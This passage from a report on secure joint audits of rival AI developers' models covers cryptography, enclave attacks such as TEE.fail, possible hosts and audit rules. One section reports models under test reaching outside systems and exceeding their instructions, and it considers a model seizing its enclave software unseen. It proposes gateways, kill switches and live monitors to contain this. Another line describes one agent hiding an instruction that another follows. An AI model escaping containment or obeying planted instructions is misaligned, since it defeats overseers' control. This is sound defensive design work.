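| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

With t = 2, three developers could combine their shares and read the fourth's weights. A joint audit should therefore use at least t = 3, which allows at most one dropout.

Communication also grows with the number of parties. Two parties send two messages to reveal a masked number. Five parties send 20 if each sends its share to all the others, or eight if one party collects the shares and announces the result. With 8-byte shares, each party would also have to store about 6 TB for every model with 744 billion weights.

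Distance between the parties adds further delay. If each token took 500 rounds of messages and each round took 4 milliseconds, the parties would spend 28 hours per episode waiting for messages.

The main danger with homomorphic encryption is that the auditor could give its decryption key to company A, which could then read everything company B's model had written. The parties could split the key so that several of them have to help with each decryption, but this would add rounds of messages.

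Zero-knowledge proofs work much the same way when more parties are involved. Each developer proves that its replies came from its own model, and everyone can check the same proof. If one developer leaves, the others' proofs remain valid.

### Uses that are practical now

These methods work well for small calculations, and a joint audit contains several.

Committing to a model is the easiest of these methods. Before the test, company A can publish a hash of its weights combined with a secret random number. The random number prevents rivals from testing guesses about the file. An arbiter can later check the file against the hash, as with the auditor's scoring code. A can also divide the file into pieces and arrange their hashes in a tree, so that it can show one piece without the rest. With 744 GB of weights and 1 MB pieces, proving that a piece belongs to the model takes 20 hashes, or 640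 bytes. The commitment doesn't prove that this model answered the auditor's questions.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) extends the idea to a model's calculations. The developer commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a small part for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full zero-knowledge proof for Llama-2-7B. The revealed part includes some of the weights, so developers should show it only to a specialist they trust.

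A developer can also prove a property of a small component. In *NanoZK* (2026), a proof for one block of a small model took five to six seconds to generate and about 20 milliseconds to check, and was 2 KB long. A similar proof could cover a small safety filter. The method doesn't scale easily, since proving an attention step only 512 numbers wide needed more than 128 GB of memory.

Combining private scores needs only addition, so it avoids triples. After release, each of the four companies could count how often its agent had broken a deal with another company's agent. Each would split its count into four shares, keep one, and give one to each of the others. Each company would then add up the shares it held and publish the sum, and the four sums would add up to the total count. No company would see another's count, although three companies could pool their counts and subtract them from the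 total to find the fourth. MPC can't detect a false count, so an auditor would have to check and sign the counts first.

The parties can also use secret sharing to control the audit's encrypted log. Bluemke and colleagues suggest requiring several parties' approval before anyone uses sensitive information. With t = 2, any three of the five parties could recover the log's key, so neither the auditor nor any one developer could open it alone.

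### Combining cryptography with enclaves

Some hybrids divide the work between an enclave and an ordinary GPU. In *SecureInfer* (2025), the enclave handles the sensitive parts of the model and the GPU does the rest. The hybrid took 2.06 times as long as the GPU alone but was 4.7 times as fast as the enclave alone.

*SpliTEE* (2026) divides the work in a similar way and uses random noise to disguise the data sent to the GPU. In its tests, a processor enclave working alone was 14 times slower than a GPU. GPUs with their own enclaves now avoid most of this slowdown. Split systems could still help a developer whose GPUs have no enclave, although the GPU's owner could read any part of the model that ran on it unprotected.

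An enclave could also act as the dealer in MPC, preparing the triples without seeing the models or the test. But the masks would have to stay secret even after the audit, because anyone who learned them could combine them with the differences recorded during the calculation to recover the weights.

For a joint audit, the most promising hybrid would run the episodes in enclaves and then prove that a sample of the replies came from the committed models. The enclaves would keep the weights and messages secret while running at nearly normal speed. The proofs would hold even if someone had broken an enclave and forged an attestation. The auditor would choose the sample after the log was complete, so a developer couldn't know in advance when it could use a different model undetected.

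If 299 randomly chosen replies from one developer all passed, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of that developer's replies came from another model. With Sable, 299 proofs of 16,384 tokens each would take about 33 hours on one GPU for a model with 32 billion weights. Solberg expects the weights to leak at 20,000 proofs, far more than 299, but each proof would still reveal a little about them. A developer would probably insist on zero-knowledge proofs, which would first have to handle much longer conversations than they do now.

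## How the protection can fail and who must still be trusted

Of the three routes, only enclaves can hide both the weights and the test questions while running large models at nearly normal speed. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the division of roles they depend on, in which one party runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data. In a joint audit, the host would run the chip, the chip maker would secure it, and the developers and auditor would control the data. This arrangement fails if the host can defeat the chip maker's protection, and in October 2025 researchers showed that a host with ordinary equipment could do so.

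### What TEE.fail showed

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. They built the device for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Two similar attacks had worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use.

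The attack worked because these processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same value, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. For some calculations, the pattern of repeats is enough to reveal a secret. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. Intel weakened the encryption on servers to protect up to 1 TB, which made room for large models but allowed this attack.

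The consequences differed between the three chip makers:

- **Intel:** Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a processor uses to prove it is genuine, from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign an attestation for any program on any machine, protected or not.
- **AMD:** They extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This was not the processor's own attestation key, but it showed that the host could steal secrets from AMD's enclaves too.
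- **Nvidia:** They did not break the GPU itself. Its attestation relies on the processor's enclave to confirm which GPU is attached, so with a forged Intel attestation they could present a GPU in another computer as their own. They then ran GPU programs with no protection at all.

One of their targets was dstack, the software that the *Cove* demonstration used.

In a joint audit, a host with such a key could start an ordinary machine and present it as company A's enclave. A's KMS would find a valid signature and the expected measurements, and release the key that decrypts the weights. The host could then copy the model, read the test and report any scores it chose.

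### The chip makers' replies and newer hardware

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and Xeon 6 among the affected processors. AMD plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. Servers already in use will therefore probably remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

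AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated policy. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack as out of scope, but AMD provided firmware updates against it because the fault was in replaceable firmware.

*Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes the same basic type of memory encryption, with an extra 28-bit check on some newer chips. The check has about a one in 268 million chance of missing a random change to a block of memory. But the device in TEE.fail only read the memory, so this check alone would not stop it.

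Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack. It encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. This should help with models that are too large for one eight-GPU machine, because they could stay inside a single protected area. Nvidia makes the rack's processors as well as its GPUs, so the published attacks on Intel and AMD do not directly apply. However, the TEE.fail attack worked even though the memory connection was encrypted. Before relying on the new rack, the parties should ask whether identical data still produces identical encrypted values, and whether outsiders with physical access have tested it.

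Some attacks don't require physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that let a server's administrator redirect some of the processor's internal traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack, called Fabricked, gave a malicious host full access to protected memory, allowed it to forge attestations and worked every time. AMD, however, rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists a risk to the system's integrity but not to confidentiality. A developer deciding whether to send in its weights should assume the more serious account is right.

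AMD released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and publicly disclosed the flaw in April 2026. Attestations include the firmware version, so the parties can refuse a machine that lacks the fix. But the fix can't recover weights stolen before it was available.

Hosts may also learn something by watching how a protected program uses memory, even if they can't read the contents. One study traced such patterns of memory use in Intel's protected virtual machines. In its response, *TDXRay*, AMD says the techniques are already known and outside the scope of its own protection.

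### Why the building is part of the security argument

After TEE.fail, the parties cannot treat an attestation as proof that a machine is physically secure. Anyone who wants an unreleased model can afford the equipment for the attack, so the main protection is restricting physical access to the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes. Large cloud companies have guards, cameras and several layers of access control, which make such an attack hard to carry out unnoticed, though an insider would have a better chance.

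The essay describes two ways to show who holds a machine. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, although Intel had not yet released the necessary tools. Under Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm which provider has the hardware. A cloud company's own signature can also show this. In the Gemini trials, Google's signature on the attestation report was evidence that the machine was in Google's cloud.

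A joint audit needs only a few machines, so the parties could inspect them together in person, record the identity of every processor and GPU in the manifest, and put the room under joint surveillance. Each KMS would then reject attestations from any other chip. Chuang and colleagues describe this kind of chip list as a stricter alternative to checking only the location. Without the list, a key from one vulnerable Intel server anywhere in the world might be enough to obtain A's weights. The parties also need to know where the chips have been, because a key extracted before the audit could still work.

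Physical control of the hardware also affects the choice between one host and separate sites. If company B keeps its enclave in its own data centre, B's weights are safer from outsiders. But B could physically attack the enclave to read the auditor's instructions or forge evidence about which model is running. The auditor would then have little more assurance about B's model than with an API.

Governments may be able to get access without entering the building. The essay cites US national security letters, which can require a company to hand over records and forbid it from telling the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The author speculates that a government with legal power over both the host and the chip maker could obtain the encrypted data and the keys. There is no evidence that this has happened to an AI audit, but developers from rival countries would have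 reason to consider the risk.

### How much of Nvidia's protection outsiders can inspect

While a large model runs, its weights are mostly in GPU memory, so the parties depend on Nvidia as well as Intel or AMD. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University examined the protection on an H100 GPU. Nvidia has published some of its drivers and attestation software, but most of the system is closed, including the GPU's firmware and important parts of CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on the GPU. The researchers therefore had to work out much of the design from patents and intercepted messages.

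One test measured how much a host could read from the GPU's control registers, which hold settings and status information. The researchers tried about 4.2 million positions. Around 333,000 returned a value other than zero or an error with protection off, compared with 1,042 with protection on. Nvidia has not documented what all of those 1,042 do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

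Gu and colleagues also studied six paths that carry data between the processor and the GPU. On five of them, they found that some information was exposed:

| Path | What the host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Commands are encrypted, but the host can track them and might reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The time taken can reveal the size of large transfers |
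| Reports of memory errors | The host can see when a new error occurs |
| Shared memory management | Some command queues are unprotected, though signatures may prevent misuse |
| Erasing GPU memory | The host can observe the process and might tamper with the signal that it is complete |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first five rows mostly concern metadata, and the researchers do not report stealing any weights or prompts. The last row matters most for an audit, because CUDA handles the model's weights, the data it processes and the programs that run it. Gu and colleagues could describe how Nvidia should protect this path but could not confirm that it does.

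The protection may still be sound, since Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to make it work and may have had the closed parts reviewed privately. But a developer that refuses to run a rival's code next to its weights without reading it would still be running Nvidia code that it hasn't read. The study also covered only one GPU at a time, so it provides no direct evidence about the eight-GPU machines that a joint audit of large models would need.

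### Using two chip vendors

Schnabl and colleagues' idea of repeating an audit on different makers' hardware makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose that Intel's and AMD's enclaves each have an independent 5% chance of being broken, and that anyone who breaks one can both read its contents and forge its output. If the parties accept a result only when both enclaves agree, a forger has to break both:

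0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Both enclaves contain the weights, however, so a thief has to break only one:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or 9.75%

| Number of vendors | Chance of a forged result | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and assuming independence is probably too generous. TEE.fail used the same kind of device against Intel and AMD, and one intruder could reach both machines if they were in the same building. Suppose 2 of the 5 percentage points come from such a shared cause. The chance of a forged result is then 2.1%, more than eight times the first estimate, and the chance of a leak is 7.9%. If both machines used Nvidia GPUs, a flaw in those GPUs would be another shared cause.

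Comparing the two results is also difficult because a model may write different messages on different hardware. The parties would have to accept small differences between the failure rates, so a forger who had broken one enclave could slightly change its result without anyone noticing.

The parties could get some of the benefit without making a second copy of the weights by running the models once and repeating only the scoring on another vendor's hardware. This would expose the test and the messages, but not the models, to a second enclave. The repeated scoring would detect false scoring but not a false log.

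Another option is to put A's and B's models on Intel machines and C's and D's on AMD machines. Each developer would still face a 5% risk. The chance of at least one leak would be 9.75%, but the chance of losing all four models would fall from 5% to 0.25%.

### Who must be honest

The next table compares the API relay, linked enclaves at an independent host, and MPC among the four developers and the auditor. The MPC entries are for a scheme in which any three of the five parties can pool their shares without learning a secret. An "honest" party is also one that keeps its own systems secure, since a hacker who takes over its machines can do whatever that party could.

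| Arrangement | Who must be honest for A's weights to stay secret? | For the tests to stay secret? | For the result to be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API relay | A and its cloud provider | The auditor, its cloud provider and every developer | Every developer, the auditor and its cloud provider |
| Linked enclaves | The chip makers, whoever controls the building, and the authors of the code in A's enclave | The chip makers, whoever controls the building, and the authors of the code in all the enclaves | All of these, plus every developer, which must supply the model it sells |
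| MPC | At least one of the other four parties, and anyone who prepares the triples | At least one of the developers, and anyone who prepares the triples | All five parties, though stronger versions can detect cheating during the calculation |

The API relay protects the weights best in practice, but it protects the tests and the result least. Enclaves reduce the need to trust competitors, but the parties have to trust suppliers and the host instead. MPC requires the least trust for secrecy, but it is far too slow for this test and provides no way to check whether a developer has entered the weights of the model it plans to sell.

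Companies could reasonably choose different arrangements for different models. An API is often enough for a released model, since the developer may care little about rivals seeing a few more outputs. If a model is unreleased and has dangerous abilities, the developer might accept an enclave only in a building it trusts.

### When the model itself is the risk

Enclaves protect a model from the host, but they don't stop the model from affecting the outside world. In 2026, models under test reached real outside systems through misconfigured networks. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, models also went beyond the scope set in their instructions. A joint audit therefore needs a barrier that works even if a model ignores its instructions or someone misconfigures the network.

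An attestation might not reveal such a mistake. If the approved software leaves a route to the internet open, the attestation will still confirm that the host is running the approved software. If the mistake is in the host's cables or switches, the attestation won't cover it.

Confidentiality also makes an escape harder to notice. In an ordinary test, staff can watch an agent's commands and intervene, but in the joint session the host can't read the enclaves' memory, the log is encrypted and nobody receives interim results. Sessions are daily and run about 13,800 episodes each, so the parties might not discover a problem until the end of the day. If a model took control of the software in its enclave, the encryption would also hide that from the host.

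The host can limit the danger without reading anything. It can connect the machines only to one another and to a single gateway, which allows traffic only to the developers' key services and the agreed destination for results. During the rehearsal, before any secrets arrive, an independent team should try to break out of the facility's network. During the test, the gateway can count the data passing through it and cut the connection if there is more than expected.

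The facility also needs a way to stop the test quickly. The developers' hourly permission checks would be too slow in an emergency, since about 575 more episodes could run before the next check. The host can stop the test by shutting down the enclave, an ability that security analyses usually treat as a weakness because it can interrupt a customer's work.

A better system would have a monitor in the relay's enclave send the host the same "continue" signal every ten seconds. If a signal failed to arrive, equipment outside the enclave would cut the power. At 100 bytes each, the signals would total 0.86 MB a day, less than a tenth of the stricter 10 MB limit on outgoing data. They would reveal almost nothing about the models because their content and timing would never change.

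The monitor could use the open-weight model that reads transcripts, but run it during the test instead of afterwards. It would sometimes miss a problem or stop a harmless episode, so the gateway should be able to trigger a shutdown independently. The auditor and every developer should also have the right to stop the test. The facility should record who stops it, since a developer might do so to avoid an embarrassing result.

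Cutting the power erases the enclaves' memory, including evidence of what went wrong. The relay should therefore save the encrypted log continuously, so the parties can open it for an investigation. A shutdown can't take back a message that has already reached an outside system, so the gateway matters even more than the power switch.

### The dispute over enclaves in AI governance

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that enclaves are not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. The paper, which covers cloud computing in general, advises customers who face that threat to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated machines in a building they control.

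ANSSI published the paper four weeks before TEE.fail and based its view on several older problems. Researchers had repeatedly found ways around the protection over the previous ten years. None of the cloud services offering protected virtual machines let customers check every stage of the start-up process. The Common Criteria, an international system for certifying security products, also had no suitable standard. ANSSI still recommends using enclaves as an extra layer of defence because they make many attacks harder.

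In a related argument quoted in the Ritual employee's essay, Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, says it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties. Glaze thinks the real benefit is making it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud provider to hand over its customers' data. The provider also has a business reason not to steal from its customers, since one whistleblower could ruin the company.

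Gloria Z argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that enclaves could let auditors check that an AI service follows safety rules without reading its users' conversations. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already designed private AI services around enclaves. Commercial demand could therefore fund much of the work that auditors need, such as software that outsiders can inspect. Gloria Z considers the security problems numerous but fixable.

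Gloria Z calls the current weaknesses unacceptable for an international treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat might control the building and pressure chip makers. The largest problem is that outsiders can't inspect how the makers design the chips or handle the root keys. Anyone with access to those keys could, in principle, create false attestations. Open chip designs may eventually help, but manufacturing would still be hard to check.

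Other sources claim more than the evidence supports. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which TEE.fail disproved. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that AI companies can use its hardware without having to trust the infrastructure provider. That may be reasonable for the provider's software and ordinary staff, but after TEE.fail, developers should ask for specific evidence before assuming that it also holds for someone who can open the server.

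ANSSI and Gloria Z disagree more about the future of the technology than about its current state. Neither would rely on current enclaves alone against a determined attacker who controls the building. A joint audit is an easier case than a treaty, because the companies take part voluntarily and the auditor doesn't have to find hidden computers. In Gloria Z's rough example, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could break a treaty's limit on computing in about 100 days by secretly using 1% of them. But a joint audit is in some ways harder than ordinary cloud computing, because it brings several competitors' valuable models together in one place.

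ANSSI's recommendation suits these conditions well. The parties should use dedicated machines in a building they have good reason to trust, with enclaves as a second barrier. Thieves would then have to get past both the physical security and the encryption.

### What attestation cannot establish

Even a genuine attestation from a well-guarded machine shows only which software a chip started. It doesn't show that the software is correct or follows the agreed rules, as Gloria Z points out. The measurement may also leave out something important. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits identified incomplete measurements as a major source of weaknesses when it reviewed WhatsApp's design. In the purchasing test, for example, the limit on the number of messages might be in a settings file that the attestation doesn't cover. The host could lower the limit so that negotiations ended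 before the agents had time to fail, and the attestation would look the same. ANSSI warns that a host can also add memory contents after start-up that the original measurement doesn't include. The approved software therefore has to refuse to run anything it hasn't checked.

A model's hash can give false assurance too. If the program hashes the weights before compressing them, or hashes only part of the model, two models that behave differently could have the same hash. The auditor should check which data the hash covers and when the program calculates it.

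Finally, attestation can't show whether the tests are any good. RAND uses "attestation" to include assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, but hardware attestation provides none of these. A company could get a valid attestation for a test of 20 short negotiations that measured only the final price. If a serious failure occurred once in 1,000 episodes, that test would have only a 2% chance of including it. The auditor should publish the number of episodes, the conditions and the outcome measures with the attestation, and ask other specialists to review the test before it begins.

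## Who could host the facility, and under what rules

The host controls the building, so it is the party best placed to attack the enclaves. As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have announced a facility that runs several developers' closed models together. The table compares the candidates on six criteria. Legal powers can help a host by letting it force developers to take part, but they may also let it demand more than a developer agreed to share.

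| Candidate | Independence | Physical security | Technical staff | Legal powers | Funding | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | From developers, but not from politicians | Strong | Strong | Sometimes considerable | Taxes | Good at home, weaker abroad |
| Federally funded research centre | As above, with more distance | Strong | Strong in security | Contract only | Taxes | As above |
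| Cloud company | Weak | Strong | Very strong | Contract only | Rent | Poor for rivals of the companies it owns or backs |
| Nonprofit | Good if developers don't control its income | Has to rent it | Small teams | Contract only | Grants and fees | Probably good |
| Industry body | Weak | Has to rent it | Borrowed from members | Contract only | Members' fees | Good for members, poor for the public |
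| Jointly governed site | Rivals check one another | Depends on the landlord | Has to hire | Contract only | Shared fees | Probably the best |

### Government institutes

The US government already has testing agreements with several rival developers. Its testing centre, part of the standards agency NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the centre in 2024 and that Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

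By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply model versions with fewer safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. But NIST has not announced any test in which the companies' models interact, or said whether the weights leave the developers' servers.

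NIST also runs a testbed, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), that several model providers can join under one participation agreement. In AITE, which NIST (2026) announced in July, data providers submit datasets that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models for testing on them. The first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August as the start of testing. AITE compares models on the same hidden data but doesn't make them work together. It is meant to keep test data out of training, so a developer would still need separate protection for its weights.

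Work on that protection has begun. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on March 27, announces joint research with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose PySyft software managed the enclave trials. The research covers evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The agreement doesn't create a facility. A similar agreement between the centre and the company Scale AI, announced in February 2025, produced its first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions, 20 months later, according to FedScoop.

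A government host could save time before a release. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers volunteer their most capable models for up to 30 days of government access before other trusted partners receive them. It also provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property terms. A joint audit of 20 working days takes 28 calendar days, so a government host could finish it within the 30 days with two to spare. If an outside host had to wait until the government's access ended, the two periods would take 58 days in total. Auditing four unreleased models together within the 30 days would require their developers' schedules to match to within two days, so the arrangement is much better suited to testing one new model against three released ones.

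The main drawback of hosting the facility in London is political. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The institute is experienced, and assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 according to Hurel and colleagues, but a host in London might now receive American models late or not at all.

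A developer from outside the US has its own reasons to avoid an American government host. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company that can't read a host's rules can hardly judge whether they protect it.

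The international network of government institutes could write common rules for a joint audit more easily than it could run one. It has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and Britain is coordinating it in 2026. It has no Chinese member, which weakens the case that it would be a more neutral host. Its discussions with industry also left open what information evaluators should share, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

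The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA would both set the standard for covered models and apply it. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which would put some distance between testers and politicians. Its examples include MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. The proposal is for US government assessments, but the same qualities would suit a host. However, the centres named already work for the Department of Defense, which would worry a foreign developer.

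### Cloud companies

The largest cloud companies have guarded buildings, plenty of GPUs and engineers who understand enclaves. They also build their own models and have invested in the developers whose secrets they would have to protect.

| Company | Its own models | Ties to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025; supplies it with chips and cloud services |
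| Microsoft | MAI | Held about 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring; agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from it |
| Amazon | Nova | Had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024; signed a $38 billion computing contract with OpenAI in November 2025 |

Later deals have probably changed these figures, so the parties should ask any candidate host to declare its current stakes and contracts. In November 2025, Nvidia, whose GPUs the enclaves would use, also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

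These ties would make rivals reluctant to use a cloud company as a host, though they don't mean that it would steal a model. In the 2026 trial, when Google was both developer and host, only one developer's weights were at stake. If Google hosted a joint audit, OpenAI would have to place its weights in the building of a direct competitor that also owns part of another participant.

A cloud company or data-centre operator could play a smaller role as landlord, supplying a locked room, power and guards while the parties bring their own machines and keep the keys. An operator with no models of its own and no stake in a developer would be preferable, even if its engineers knew less about AI.

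### Nonprofits and industry bodies

AVERI, which tested Gemini in the 2026 trial, has published the most detailed plan for auditing AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an auditor can see. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an AAL-1 audit takes weeks and uses limited private information, an AAL-2 audit takes months and adds material such as staff interviews, and an AAL-3 audit takes years and gives auditors access to nearly everything. AAL-4 involves continuous auditing over years to detect deliberate deception.

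Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers now and AAL-2 for the most advanced ones soon. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The purchasing test, at 20 working days, would be closest to AAL-1. The levels apply to audits of one company at a time. If an auditor had checked company A at AAL-2 and company B at AAL-1, a finding about how their models behave together would warrant only AAL-1 confidence, because company B might have supplied the wrong model.

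The safeguards Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors' independence would also work for a host. Auditors would disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient terms, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They also want payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. AVERI might not want to be the host, though. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI as a standard-setter that doesn't perform audits, despite its part in the Gemini trial, and notes that AVERI's plan leaves open who would do the work and who would pay.

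MLCommons already keeps a private benchmark and has more experience running shared tests, but its members include technology companies, some of them developers. It would probably be better suited to keeping the test than to hosting the models' weights.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has even closer ties to developers. Hurel and colleagues report that it sees three uses for outside assessors: confirming that a developer's tests are sound, checking the developer's claims by independent methods, and adding to the developer's capacity. All three start from one developer's own testing. The Forum could help rivals agree on message formats and attestation rules, but the public would have little reason to trust its verdict on its members' models.

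### A jointly governed site

The developers and the auditor could create a small company or trust that owns the machines and rents a room. Its board might have one seat for each of the four developers, one for the auditor and four for people with no stake in any of them. Each developer should be able to veto changes that could expose its secrets, but not the audit's findings.

Computing would be a small part of the cost. The full purchasing test uses four machines with eight GPUs each for 312 hours, or about 10,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, that is $40,000. Ten staff at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, or $625,000 per developer. Guards, insurance and lawyers would add to this, but the total would still be modest for these companies. Developers should pay in advance, with no refund if they dislike the result.

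This looks like the best choice for a first joint audit of commercially sensitive models, because rivals that distrust one another have a strong incentive to watch the room. If the models have dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, a research centre with cleared staff would be safer, even though it would exclude some foreign developers.

### The Huawei precedent

Britain has tried outside inspection of a company's secrets before. In 2010, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined the products it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, which Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised in 2013 as self-policing.

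The government responded by creating an oversight board in 2014. Its chair was the head of cybersecurity at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Government departments and phone companies also had seats. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

Company funding did not prevent harsh findings. In its 2019 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment posed no risk to national security. The centre had struggled to confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. Reproducible builds would solve the same problem for an enclave. In one product, the centre's staff found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre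 attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

The oversight board is the useful part of this precedent for a joint audit, because it had the authority to publish information that Huawei would have preferred to keep private. The staffing arrangement is harder to copy. Huawei could employ the cleared inspectors itself because the centre examined only Huawei's products, but in a joint audit one developer would never accept inspectors employed by another. The British government also had leverage because Huawei wanted to keep selling to British phone companies, and a voluntary audit has no similar leverage over developers.

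The centre couldn't protect Huawei's place in the market either. In May 2020, the US tightened export rules on the chips Huawei used. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's future products, and in July the British government ordered phone companies to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. A joint audit could likewise fail because of a decision by a government that isn't involved in it.

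### Rules for the audit

All the developers should approve the test specification, but not the individual questions, since reviewing them would give away the test. If a developer objects to a measure, a technical referee should decide whether it exposes a secret or is merely inconvenient. The host should have no vote on the test.

The auditor should send draft findings to all affected developers at the same time, with each company's private details removed from the others' copies. The developers could then have ten working days to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a right of reply, provided it doesn't let developers influence the conclusions. The auditor should report urgent dangers sooner. For example, if one developer's model can make another's reveal confidential data, and the second model is already on sale, the auditor should tell the second developer that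 day.

Attribution is harder when two models fail together. Suppose that the buyer and seller break an agreed rule in 4% of episodes when the models come from A and B, with the same haulier throughout. The auditor replaces each in turn:

| Buyer | Seller | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4.0% |
| A | D | 0.3% |
| C | B | 0.4% |
| C | D | 0.1% |

The part that belongs to the pairing is

4.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.4 percentage points.

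Neither model causes much trouble with the other partners, so blaming A or B alone would be misleading. The report should describe what each model did and which change by which developer would have prevented the failure. If A's model hid an instruction in an offer and B's model followed it, both companies have something to fix. The contract should say that the audit doesn't decide whether either company is legally responsible, which is a question for a court.

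The parties could borrow a publication rule from software security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. After that, the auditor would publish a summary whether or not the developers had finished their fixes. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted reports for the public and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. In a joint audit, each board needs its own version of the full report that leaves out its rivals' results.

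A developer should be free to withdraw without explanation until it releases its key. If it withdraws later, the auditor should publicly disclose the withdrawal and its date, because readers might otherwise assume that the developer had never joined.

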